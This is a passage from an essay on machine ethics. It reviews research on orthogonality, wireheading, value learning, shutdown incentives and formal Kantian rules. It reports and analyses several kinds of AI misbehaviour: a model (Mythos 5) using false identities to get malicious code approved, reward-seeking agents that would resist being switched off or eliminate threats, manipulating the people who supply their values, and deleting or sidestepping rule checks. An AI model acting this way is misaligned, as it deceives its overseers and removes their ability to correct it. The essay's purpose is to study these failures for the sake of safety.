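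Miller and colleagues give three conditions likely to hold in most such cases: the machine expects the change to serve its old utility function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. Noticing and using such an opportunity takes intelligence, so they count these cases against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which intelligence and goals can combine freely in any environment. The cases do not count against a weaker form, on which almost every combination is possible in some environment. A machine far more powerful than everyone around it would have no such reason to change its utility function.

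The new goal need not be moral. A machine that has to divide $100 with another agent could gain by coming to hate any share below $80, if the other agent can see this. It might also come to desire revenge, to make its threats believable. Miller and colleagues expect that when many equally capable machines compete to survive, each will give up nearly all of its original goal for whichever goal best influences its rivals.

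Intelligence can therefore change a machine's goals, but how they change depends on who has power over the machine and what they can observe. Goals are hard to observe in current language models because no line of their code specifies one. Miller and colleagues add that a machine might arrange to switch back to its old utility function later. A specification should state whether a machine may alter its own goals and require the machine's operators to look for ways an earlier goal could return.

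### Intelligence shaped by evolution

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that intelligence and values are inseparable in living things because they evolved together. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. The taste is both a prediction that the berry is harmful and a judgement that it is bad.

An agent also uses its values to pick out what is relevant. Without them, it would face the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining every consequence that might matter. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns, there are roughly $30^{60}$, or $4 \times 10^{88}$, possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. Ordinary life is far more complex than chess.

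Heylighen thinks the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn human values along with human knowledge. They pick plausible continuations of a text, and most of what people write treats cruelty as unacceptable. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not propose human flesh as a raw material, however intelligent it was, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation.

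The frame problem shows that an intelligent agent needs some sense of what matters to its task, but this sense need not be moral. Deep Blue couldn't examine every possible game, so it scored positions a limited number of moves ahead. It beat Kasparov this way, although the scores had nothing to do with kindness. Evolved values are not reliably kind either, since natural selection promotes selfishness, as Heylighen acknowledges.

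People also write thrillers, propaganda and instructions for fraud, so a harmful continuation can be plausible in the right context. In the cybersecurity test that Fourie describes, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to get malicious code approved. Commonsense morality would have ruled out both steps. Heylighen's account explains why a language model, unlike AIXI, tends to start with something like human values. But it doesn't show that those values would last if someone later trained the model for a different goal. Heylighen himself wants developers to train models to refuse harmful requests, and accepts that users may find ways around this.

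### Ability and moral conduct in current models

Heylighen cites studies suggesting that language models get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general. *MoReBench* (2025), which scores models' reasoning about moral problems against criteria written by people, gives less support to that view. The correlations between these scores and four measures of general performance (user preference, general reasoning, mathematics and programming) ranged from −0.115 to 0.429. Even the highest accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in moral reasoning scores. On average, the models scored 85.1% for avoiding harmful outcomes but 64.9% for the logic of their moral reasoning, so an acceptable recommendation could rest on poor reasons.

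*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) disputes the low marks. In its study, models wrote criteria for judging a moral analysis, as the human contributors had done. The models' criteria matched the human ones better than the models' answers had. Many of the remaining differences could have arisen because most moral problems involve so many considerations. The result suggests that models understand more about ethics than the low marks indicated, but it concerns their analysis of cases, not their conduct.

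*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) rated the answers of 13 models on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from self-interest to universal principles. Eight measures of the language in the answers, including length and sentence complexity, did not reliably predict a model's stage. This is weak evidence about intelligence, because a study with eight measures and only 13 models could have missed a substantial relationship, and sentence complexity is a poor measure of the ability to achieve goals in many environments.

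Evidence about how models act is more relevant to a specification. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests models as agents and scores their propensity for unsafe behaviour. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a widely used rating of general ability. Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, had a much lower propensity for unsafe behaviour than most of the models rated above it. The study concludes that developers must treat safety as a separate objective, because it does not simply follow from greater ability.

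The tests themselves may account for part of these weak correlations. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that three safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently, and that the median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. Under one scoring method, a program that gave the same verdict in every case would have beaten five of the 21 real models. Small samples were also misleading, since the correlation between one safety measure and a test of general knowledge was 0.85 for the first nine models but 0.16 for twenty. If safety tests correlate this weakly with one another, their weak correlation with ability does not prove that safety and ability are unrelated.

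A single striking failure would not settle whether general intelligence brings moral judgement with it. Suppose tests showed that a highly capable model did not reliably stay within the scope it was authorised to act in. That would be good evidence that the developer's training had produced great ability without reliable conduct. It would be weaker evidence about the orthogonality thesis, which concerns every possible combination of intelligence and goals, because the developer tested only one model. Developers train the same model for ability and for behaviour, so the failure may come from a badly chosen reward, a gap in the training examples or a misunderstood instruction. Someone who believes that morality comes with intelligence can also always reply that the model was not yet intelligent enough. A model that passed every test would not refute the thesis either, since its developers would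 have trained it to behave well.

An experiment could test the idea more directly by training copies of one model towards different goals, some of them harmful, and then making all the copies more capable. If the copies with harmful goals kept falling behind, or drifted towards decent behaviour without being trained to, the thesis would look less plausible for machines of that kind. The results would cover only the levels of ability the experimenters reached, so a specification should require new tests of conduct whenever developers make a model more capable, even if the previous version behaved well.

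## Writing the ethics as a goal or as rules

A generally intelligent machine may not develop decent goals on its own, so its designers have to specify its ethics, either as a goal to pursue or as rules to follow. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) consider the hardest case, in which the machine has improved itself until people can no longer stop it from achieving its goals. Its designers then cannot correct what they wrote.

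### The machine superoptimizer

Muehlhauser and Helm avoid the word "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with good character. Laypeople tend to expect intelligent people to be careful, efficient, honest and reliable. In China, the concept of intelligence often includes modesty. Researchers make similar assumptions. J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines might become more moral than people, partly because people with higher IQs tend to commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human minds and social systems that might explain this correlation.

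"Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" uses the term *machine superoptimizer* for a machine that is very capable of achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would be extremely good at that, but this wouldn't imply that it would be honest about what it was doing or would ever decide it had made enough.

This is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition, and Muehlhauser and Helm accept Legg's wording. But they regard his formula as only a preliminary step, because it measures how well an agent collects reward rather than how well it achieves goals about the state of the world, and because it treats the agent as separate from that world.

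The term "superoptimizer" removes the flattering associations, but a superoptimizer has instrumental intelligence by definition. Using the term therefore leaves open whether highly intelligent machines in general would reconsider their goals. The argument that follows applies to machines that would not.

### Moral theories under literal enforcement

To test moral theories, Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a genie that will return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told. It has *superpower*, so it can reach its goals by methods nobody expected, and *literalness*, so it follows the exact specification and ignores common sense. They argue that a superoptimizer would resemble it in both respects, and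 they work out what such a machine might do with several theories:

- *Hedonistic utilitarianism* tells it to maximise pleasure. If the designers define pleasure by its mechanism in the human brain, the machine could alter people's brains so that lying still on the ground felt as pleasant as possible. If they define it as any reward signal, the machine could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal at the highest number it can hold.
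- *Negative utilitarianism* tells it to minimise suffering, which it could do by killing everyone painlessly.
- *Desire-satisfaction utilitarianism* tells it to give people what they want. People's preferences are often inconsistent, and satisfying one person can mean frustrating another. The machine could avoid both difficulties by making everyone want nothing except to lie on the ground.

In their view, rules work no better. Two rules can conflict, a set of rules can leave gaps, and even a single rule against harming humans fails when every option, including doing nothing, harms someone. If designers keep the rules separate from the machine's goals, the rules become obstacles to those goals, and the machine could delete the code that contains them or build another machine without that code. If designers write "do not harm humans" into the goals, they have to define harm, and defining it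 in terms of pain raises the same problems as defining pleasure.

How much of this applies to ordinary machines depends on their power. Suppose a machine's goal is to have as many seedlings alive as possible at the end of the month. A superoptimizer might cover the whole county with cress, but a machine that can only operate a watering can would do roughly what the grower intended. The grower could also change the weaker machine's goal after a bad week, while the genie never accepts a correction. The argument about rules is also weaker for less powerful machines. A clinic's scheduling agent cannot delete a permission check on another computer unless it can break into that computer. But less powerful machines can still look for ways around a check, as Mythos 5 did when it used false identities to seek approval for malicious code.

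A machine this capable could predict exactly what people meant by their instructions, so if it took them literally, it would be because of its goal, not because it misunderstood them. Designers could therefore try to write a goal that refers to what people would really want, as Muehlhauser and Helm recommend.

### Ideal preferences

People's present wishes are a poor basis for such a goal, partly because people don't know their own motives well. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice and readily explained a choice they had not made. One said he liked the woman's smile, although he had chosen a solemn face.

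*Ideal preference theories* define what is good for people as what they would want under better conditions, such as knowing more. They build on people's desires about their own desires, as when someone craves cake but wishes the craving would stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in 2004 under the name *coherent extrapolated volition*. His proposed goal is what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had developed further together. The goal includes these wishes only as far as they would agree.

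Muehlhauser and Helm argue that the goal would allow for moral progress, whereas a fixed list of values would preserve the opinions of whoever wrote it. Reflection may also remove contradictions within one person's preferences and bring different people's values closer together. The brain seems to value options both through deliberate planning and through habits that repeat whatever worked before. If inconsistent choices come from mixing the two, they suggest, researchers might be able to start by extracting a consistent utility function from the deliberate system alone.

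This recommendation depends heavily on how Muehlhauser and Helm test theories. They reject each rival theory because it would produce a universe that people don't want, and a theory defined by what people would want on reflection can hardly fail that test. But to apply the definition, a machine needs an algorithm for working out what people would want if they knew more. A machine that follows instructions literally would act on that algorithm's mistakes, just as it would act on a mistaken theory of pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm have no such algorithm to test. They leave open whose values to extrapolate, how far the results would agree, whether a computer could do the calculation, and whether doing it would cause harm.

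Their case is a convincing reason for research, but engineers can't build anything from it yet. It also matters most for a machine that nobody can correct. If a clinic can revise its machine's instructions every year, its staff and patients can do some of the reflecting themselves.

### Why a reward maximiser seizes its reward

Muehlhauser and Helm assume a machine with a utility function because a reinforcement learner might take control of its own reward. This is called *wireheading*, and the gardening machine that puts its probe in a glass of water is an example. The term recalls experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner found that electrically stimulating certain regions of a rat's brain worked as a reward.

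A badly written reward can produce unwanted behavior even when the reward signal works as designed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites a program for a boat-racing game that went in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of winning the race, because its designers had rewarded the wrong thing. A better-written reward could have fixed that, but it would not fix wireheading, which makes the signal independent of whatever the designers rewarded.

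The standard analysis comes from Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They place a *delusion box* between an AIXI-like agent and the rest of the world. On each turn, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program $d_t$ for the box, so that it receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

where $o^e_t$ is what the world sends and $o_t$ is what reaches the agent. At first the box changes nothing. An agent that maximises reward can program it to replace every reward with 1, the maximum.

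A simple comparison shows when it will do so. Let $P$ be the probability that the agent assigns to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it can expect if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, even if the agent would earn the maximum in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

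$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that earns an average of 0.5 honestly will switch by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. This involves no error in the agent's reasoning, because seizing the signal is the best way to maximise the quantity specified by the formula.

Replacing the reward with a goal is not enough. Ring and Orseau also examine an agent with a goal defined by its observations, and this agent uses the box to produce the observations that count as success. An agent that tries to predict its observations uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing new about the world from observations it fabricates. But an agent that values only knowledge has no reason to spare the people it learns from, so this result is little help in specifying ethics.

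Ring and Orseau's next result suggests that a machine could still be dangerous after it has seized its reward. They let the environment rewrite the agent's code and analyse a simplified case in which only one other program could replace the agent's. Once the agent has fixed its reward at the maximum, only losing its code can lower it, so the best reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. Ring and Orseau expect some agents with goals to look for a safe place in which to use the box, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Those threats would obviously include people who might switch the machine off.

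### Dewey's value learner

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that starts with a set of candidate utility functions and treats the correct one as unknown, instead of treating reward as its goal. *Value learning* means inferring from evidence what to value. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that delivers a sandwich. The right destination depends on whether the customer is at home or at work, so the drone changes its estimate of the correct utility function when it learns where the customer is.

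In simplified notation, the agent chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a complete history of observations and actions that could follow from action $a$, and $U$ is a candidate utility function. $P(h \mid a)$ is the probability of that history, and $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is correct given $h$. The agent scores each possible history with every candidate, averages those scores weighted by $P(U \mid h)$, and then averages the results over all histories weighted by $P(h \mid a)$.

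In an invented example, a clinic's machine finds a large batch of old records. The clinic may want the storage space, or it may need the records for a legal case. The machine can delete the records (action A) or move them to an archive (action B).

| Action | Score if the clinic wants space | Score if it needs the records | Average at 90% for "wants space" | Average at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
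| A: delete | 10 | −50 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| B: archive | 6 | 5 | 5.9 | 5.95 |

If $p$ is the probability that the clinic wants space, the expected utility of deleting is $10p - 50(1-p)$ and that of archiving is $6p + 5(1-p)$. Deleting has the higher expected utility only if $p$ is above 55/59, or about 0.93. A machine that acted only on the more likely utility function would delete the records even if $p$ were 0.51.

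The formula also gives the machine a reason to ask. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and asking loses the machine 1 point but produces a reliable answer. Its expected score if it asks is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 5 - 1 = 8.5$, which is higher than if it archives at once.

The caution in this example depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score in the "needs the records" column by ten wouldn't change how that utility function ranks outcomes or the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but it would lower the threshold for deleting from 0.93 to 0.58. Two utility functions have no natural common unit, so whoever sets the scales decides how much weight each moral view gets. Everitt and colleagues mention an alternative by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, which judges each option by its worst score under any of the candidate utility functions. That method would choose the archive here, whatever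 $p$ was. But a single far-fetched moral theory could then rule out almost any option, so designers would have to be strict about which theories they included.

Value learning can also reintroduce a form of wireheading. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines agents that interfere with how they learn their values. Suppose the clinic's machine can word its question so that the receptionist always says "yes, delete them", and its rules treat any "yes" as proof that the clinic wants space. A leading question then gives $10 - 1 = 9$, while an honest one has an expected utility of 8.5, so the machine does better by making the convenient utility function look correct.

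Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem entirely. Everitt and colleagues report that an agent has much less incentive to corrupt the evidence if it can check several sources against one another. In the clinic, for example, the machine might also have to consult the lawyer. Designers can also address the fault directly by not counting a "yes" as evidence when the machine would have obtained it either way.

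In Dewey's design, people therefore still make ethical decisions when they choose the candidate utility functions, their initial probabilities and what counts as evidence for each. They could still write a candidate that scores only what the machine observes, and a delusion box could satisfy that one too.

### Hibbard's utility functions

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) avoids the delusion box by changing what the utility function scores. With a *model-based utility function*, the agent uses its history to build a model of its environment, then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model. A gardening machine of this kind would find thirty moist readings in a row inconsistent with its model of soil. It would infer that the probe had jammed and score the month by the probable condition of the seedlings. Putting the probe in a glass of water would not raise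 its utility, because its model would include the glass.

The method works only if the model is accurate. Hibbard's note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. Hibbard argues that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. The designers also have to find the part of the model that represents the seedlings. That is easy if they wrote the model, but Hibbard expects advanced systems to learn models of society too complex for any person to understand.

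For that reason he wants machines to learn human values statistically instead of having people write them out. This creates a new danger, which he calls *corrupting the reward generator*. If utility depends on how satisfied people are, the machine can raise it by changing the people, much as the superoptimizer did with their desires. To prevent this, Hibbard proposes a utility function with three arguments, which evaluates the world at one time by the values of people at another. A machine that evaluated the world of 2040 by the values people held in 2026 would not gain utility by making them easier to please.

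The drawback of this remedy is that people in 2040 may have changed their minds for good reasons. Muehlhauser and Helm favoured ideal preferences partly to avoid fixing values on the day someone programs them. Hibbard discusses systems that adapt as humanity's values evolve, but any such system needs a way to distinguish people who have reflected from people the machine has manipulated. He also concedes that his overall design is "collectivist and intrusive", which does not match his own somewhat libertarian instincts.

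Hibbard prefers utility functions to rules because a utility function gives an answer even when two rules conflict. If someone can rank every pair of outcomes and the rankings contain no cycles, a utility function can represent those rankings. It can also include the preferences behind a set of rules.

However, turning a rule into a numerical penalty changes the rule. Suppose breaching a patient's confidence loses 1,000 points, and an action that would otherwise gain 5 points risks such a breach. The machine will act whenever the risk is below 0.5%. That may be sensible for confidentiality, since a clinic that accepted no risk could never send a letter. But people who say "never" about torture do not usually mean "only for a large enough benefit", and increasing the penalty only raises the benefit required.

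A written goal also helps only as long as the machine keeps it. Everitt and colleagues list three conditions under which a machine would protect its goal, as Häggström's paperclip maximiser did. The machine must evaluate the future by its current utility function, it must correctly predict how changing itself would alter its behaviour, and the utility function must not favour such changes. They warn that learned utility functions may violate the last condition, so designs that don't require people to write out their values can also be less stable.

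### The reward scale and the agent's death

The range of numbers that designers use for reward can affect how an agent behaves. Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change the agent's choices, because all the options improve equally. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that it can change the choices of AIXI-like agents when an action can end the agent's existence.

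AIXI's mixture of environments includes programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die:

$$L(h, a) = 1 - \sum_e P(e \mid h, a)$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the action and $e$ ranges over the observations and rewards that could follow. They prove that this kind of death is equivalent, for an agent that maximises reward, to entering a state that pays 0 for ever. Nobody wrote that value into the agent. It follows from the way the formula adds up rewards.

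Suppose an agent can either earn a reward of 0.6 on each of its next ten turns or take an action that kills it at once. Staying alive is worth 6 and dying is worth 0, so it stays alive. If we subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, staying alive is worth −4 and dying is still worth 0. The agent now chooses to die, even though its tasks and its ranking of rewards haven't changed.

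Martin and colleagues prove this for an agent that already knows its environment. If all rewards are at least 0, the agent avoids certain death whenever another action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death whenever an action is certain to cause it. AIXI has to learn about its environment, and it can only learn from turns that it survives, so surviving risks makes it believe it is safer. Suppose it starts out giving equal probability to a safe world and to one that kills it with a probability of 10% every turn. After it survives twenty turns, the probability it gives to the dangerous world has fallen to about 11%, even if it is in the dangerous world.

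Some researchers tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that a machine destroys itself when it becomes capable enough to find out how. They acknowledge that such a machine would itself be dangerous and would need a safe way to self-destruct. A machine that controls a power station, for example, should not have an incentive to do so.

Legg and Hutter's measure uses rewards from 0 to 1, and on that scale death is the worst possible outcome. Designers who copy this scale unintentionally give the machine an incentive to resist being switched off. They can avoid this by including shutdown in the machine's model of the world and deliberately assigning it a value. Everitt and colleagues describe work that goes further and adjusts the reward so that the agent is indifferent to whether people shut it down.

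### Kant's universal law as a formal rule

Utility functions and rewards evaluate what happens, but many people also care about why an agent acts. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) sets out a logic that judges an action together with its purpose. Kant held that one should act only on a *maxim*, or personal principle, that one could at the same time will as a universal law. In Olson's logic, a maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose".

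Philosophers disagree about how a maxim can fail Kant's test. One reading looks for a law that nobody could even conceive of, but it has trouble with murder, since a world full of murderers is easy to conceive of. Olson uses a practical reading, on which a maxim is permissible only if the action would still achieve its purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose acted the same way. In symbols,

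$$\text{Perm}(M) \iff \Gamma,\ \text{Wills}(a, UL(M)) \wedge \text{Wills}(a, M) \nvdash \bot$$

where $M$ is agent $a$'s maxim, $UL(M)$ is its universal version and $\Gamma$ is a set of background facts. The right-hand side means that no contradiction follows from the facts when the agent wills both the maxim and the universal law.

The main example is Karli, who wants money to travel and considers borrowing it from Jan on a false promise to repay. If her maxim were a universal law, everyone who wants travel money would make a false promise to somebody. Olson supplies three facts: someone else also wants travel money, a promise produces money only if the other person believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. By willing the universal law, Karli wills a world with false promises, where nobody believes a promise and so promising produces no money. But to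 act on her maxim, she must take her promise to be a way to get money. This is a contradiction, so the maxim is impermissible.

Olson gives similar proofs against murdering a rival candidate to get a secure job and against always refusing to help others in order to have more leisure. In the first case, Karli would herself be the target of another candidate. In the second, the universal law would leave her without the help everyone needs to stay alive, and a dead person cannot will anything. Olson also argues, without a formal proof, that the logic would allow a surgeon to cut a willing patient to save the patient's life. A plain rule against harm would need an exception for such surgery.

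The proofs contain no premise such as "lying is wrong", but they rely on the facts a person chooses to encode. One of these, that people believe promises only when nobody makes false ones, is too strong, because it means a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust. If someone also encodes the fact that somebody once broke a promise made in bad faith, the same steps prove that Karli must not borrow money even on an honest promise. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional abuse and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic.

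A person or another program also has to formulate the maxim. Olson notes that Karli's murder of Jan might pass the test under the description "destroys a collection of cells", which is true but leaves out what matters. He acknowledges that choosing the right description may still take moral judgement. A machine that benefits from getting its plans approved would have a reason to search for such descriptions, so the component that describes a plan should not benefit from its approval.

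Permissibility is also hard to check. A program can confirm a contradiction by finding one, but in a logic this expressive, no general method can confirm for every set of facts that there is no contradiction. Olson's default treats a maxim as impermissible unless it is provably permissible in the logic. A machine that followed this default under a time limit would refuse some harmless actions because it couldn't prove them permissible in time.

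Muehlhauser and Helm predicted that a Kantian machine would fail because of a superoptimizer's power and literalness, though they didn't work out how. Olson's proofs suggest one way. In them, Karli's maxims fail because others could kill her and she needs their help. A machine with backup copies and its own power supply might need no help from anyone. The proof that it must sometimes help others would then fail, because that proof depends on the premise that it needs help.

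The logic applies to any agent with purposes and needs no definition of general intelligence. It contains no environments to sum over, no reward and no measure of complexity. It does assume that agents are ideally rational. They do not will contradictory things, they will everything that follows from what they will, and their actions cause what they intend. No real machine meets that standard, and a machine's score for universal intelligence wouldn't show how close it comes.

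A definition of intelligence becomes relevant again when engineers apply the logic. For a machine that only handles loans, engineers could write down the facts about promises and check them. A machine that works in thousands of settings would need facts about all of them, including ones its designers never thought of, so it would have to learn most of those facts itself. The logic can then be no more reliable than the machine's knowledge of the world and its descriptions of its own plans.

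## Having the machine learn what people judge ethical

Designers who can't write down the ethics of a general machine can have it learn them from people. They then have to decide what the machine should treat as evidence of people's values, and how it should generalize from that evidence to new situations.

### Rewards that only start the learning

Dewey's value learner needs people to supply its candidate utility functions. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, want a machine to form its values gradually, as a child does. Their modified version of AIXI receives two kinds of reward. *Somatic* rewards work like bodily pleasure and pain, while *social* rewards come from people who already have good values. The agent uses these rewards to learn which states of the world people value, and afterwards it pursues those states. It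 must not pursue the rewards themselves, because it might then seize control of the reward signal or force people to smile.

Ordinary AIXI has nothing to attach such values to. Each program it considers describes the whole environment, and no part of the program has to correspond to, say, an injured person. Potapov and Rodionov therefore add a *representation*, a program $S$ that rebuilds each stretch of experience $f_i$ from a short description $q_i$:

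$$U(S q_i) = f_i, \quad \text{with } S \text{ chosen to minimise } \ell(S) + \sum_i \ell(q_i)$$

Here $U$ is the reference machine and $\ell$ is length in bits. If $S$ contains everything that mornings in a greenhouse have in common, a description can be as short as "dry, wilting". The agent attaches values to these descriptions. As it learns more, it builds further representations that describe patterns among the earlier descriptions. The earlier values stay fixed, and people can appeal to them when they teach new ones.

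Hibbard suggested that a machine should first safely learn a model of people and only then act. Potapov and Rodionov reply that the model will never be finished, since new people keep being born. They argue that the machine can act before the model is complete, because an infant machine lacks the concepts to form a dangerous plan. This is reassuring only if the machine's values develop as fast as its abilities. They admit they cannot prove their approach safe.

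They tested part of it with a simple reinforcement learner in small artificial worlds. Each world had ten levels of five states, and one state on the last level was dangerous. Leaving that state earned a social reward of −100, while the somatic rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, unrelated to the danger. After a training period, the experimenters changed the somatic rewards and, for two of the three agents, switched off the social ones. One of these two agents had kept a copy of the values it had learned and added them to its later rewards. The table gives the percentage of bad states for each agent.

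| World | Social rewards left on | Switched off | Switched off, learned values kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance involved | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| Chance affects results | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Chance, with a more regular layout | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |

The agent that kept its learned values did about as well as the one people continued to teach. But the danger never moved, so the agent only had to remember its location. Recognising a new danger of the same kind would have been a much harder test.

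Potapov and Rodionov also want the machine to adopt values that nobody teaches it directly. Their modified AIXI can describe its environment as a set of separate agents, each with its own program and history, plus everything else. If other agents exist, this description eventually becomes shorter than one without them, so a preference for short programs favours it. In an experiment with two agents, the two-agent description was longer at first but became the shorter of the two as the history grew. The experimenters supplied both descriptions, so the learner did not have to find them.

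In another experiment, the learner repeated one action in a given state and counted how often that state came up again. It used this frequency to estimate how much the other agent liked the action. When the learner acted on these estimates, the other agent earned almost as much reward as when the learner received that agent's rewards directly. The method works if the other agent is good at getting what it wants. It would be less reliable with a care-home resident who keeps returning to a locked door, because she may want to go out or may have forgotten that the door is locked.

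### From examples to a rule

People can also give the machine examples of ethical conduct. *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Bennett and Maruyama, 2021) describes a machine that turns such examples into an explicit rule. Suppose a care robot can either lift a resident or leave her where she is. Each example is a pair $(s, r)$ of a situation $s$ and the robot's response $r$. In one such pair, $s$ is that the resident agrees to be lifted, and $r$ is to lift her.

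The ethics can then take two forms. One is the set $D$ of all ethical pairs, which is too large to write out. The other is a rule $c$ that is true of a pair exactly when the pair is ethical. With the rule, the robot could work out a response to a situation nobody had listed.

People give the robot an *ostensive definition*, a set of ethical pairs for some of the situations. The robot has to infer from these an *intensional definition*, the rule that all ethical pairs have in common. Usually, many rules fit the examples. Bennett and Maruyama choose the *weakest*, the one that rules out the fewest further cases, because they think it is the most likely to hold in situations outside the examples.

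The robot then makes the rule part of every goal. If someone asks it to clear a corridor, its goal becomes clearing the corridor in a way that satisfies the rule. Because the rule is a sentence, the robot can also give it as a reason for what it did. Bennett and Maruyama argue that this makes the machine trustworthy even if its behaviour changes as it learns. They grant that the rule may be too complex to interpret easily, in which case the explanation would be of limited use to a resident or an inspector.

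The words in the rule also need meanings. Bennett and Maruyama regarded GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a mimic that related words only to other words, and they cited its failures at arithmetic with large numbers. Those failures are weak evidence about later models, but the question of how a machine's words connect to the world remains. Bennett and Maruyama propose grounding symbols in perception. At the lowest level, the machine's symbols are the states of its sensors and motors. It learns a word such as "horse" from the sights, sounds and circumstances that accompany people's use of it, again by looking for the weakest rule that fits. It learns "ethical" in the same way, from what people do as well as what they say.

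### Empathy through shared symbols

A symbol learned like this applies both to what the machine does and to what it sees others do. Bennett and Maruyama compare this to *mirror neurons*, brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. If the robot has a record of its own falls, seeing a resident fall would bring up the same symbol and the robot's own experience of falling. The robot could then infer that the resident wants help.

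This requires the robot to have something like pain, an objective function that penalizes falls. Bennett and Maruyama acknowledge that such functions seem very hard to build. Without one, the robot could still learn to connect falls with people's visible distress, but it would have less reason to care about it.

In the master's dissertation *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for similar patterns in small artificial neural networks. Wyrick trained them on *Frog and Toad*, a game designed to encourage cooperation, in which losing energy represents distress. An index compared each network's internal activity across pairs of scenarios to measure how far the same parts responded to distress in either character. Wyrick reports that shared patterns emerged when a network was a suitable size and the game closely linked the two characters. A network with too much capacity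 can memorise each situation separately instead of relying on a shared pattern. Wyrick also traced circuits in the networks that supported self-preservation and helping.

The experiment provides some evidence that networks can represent their own distress and another's in the same way. It is much weaker evidence that this would make a machine kind, because the game favoured cooperation and a machine that wanted to hurt people would also benefit from representing their pain accurately. Wyrick notes that even in humans, feeling another's distress can lead to favouritism, or to relieving one's own discomfort instead of helping. A care robot that copied this would need a fairness rule in addition to empathy.

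### The weakest rule and the shortest

Choosing the weakest rule departs from the usual form of Occam's razor, which favours the shortest. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) distinguishes weakness from length. The *weakness* of a statement is the number of more detailed statements that contain it. A short statement can be very strong, like Bennett's example "all things are blue crabs", and a long one can assert almost nothing.

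Bennett compared the two methods on binary addition and multiplication. Each task had 16 correct strings of eight digits, four for the input and four for the answer. A program received some of the strings and found the weakest rule and the shortest rule that fitted them. It then used each rule to reconstruct all 16 strings from versions with one digit missing. A trial counted as a success only if the rule produced exactly the right set.

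| Strings seen, out of 16 | Addition: weakest | Addition: shortest | Multiplication: weakest | Multiplication: shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest rule succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. The smallest of these differences, for addition with six strings, is well within the margin of error, but the differences with 14 strings are large.

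The failures matter more for ethics. Even after the program had seen 14 of the 16 correct strings, the weakest rule failed in about a third of the addition trials and more than half of the multiplication trials. On average, it recovered 98% of the correct strings for addition and 96% for multiplication. But these averages do not count any wrong strings the rule also accepted, and a rule for a care robot has to reject wrong responses as well as accept right ones.

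Bennett also offers a proof that choosing the weakest rule gives the best chance of generalising if all tasks are equally likely. A follow-up, *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), adds that under the same assumption no other way of choosing needs fewer examples. But people's ethics is not a random draw from all possible tasks, so the assumption needs checking against a moral case.

### A care robot in danger

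Suppose the robot's situations differ in only two ways, whether the resident consents and whether there is danger. With two possible responses to each of the four situations, there are eight pairs of situation and response. The examples come from quiet afternoons, so they cover only the two situations without danger.

| Situation | Example given | "Lift exactly when there is consent" | The same rule, but anything goes in danger |
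|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, no danger | Lift | Lift | Lift |
| No consent, no danger | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| Consent, danger | None | Lift | Lift or leave |
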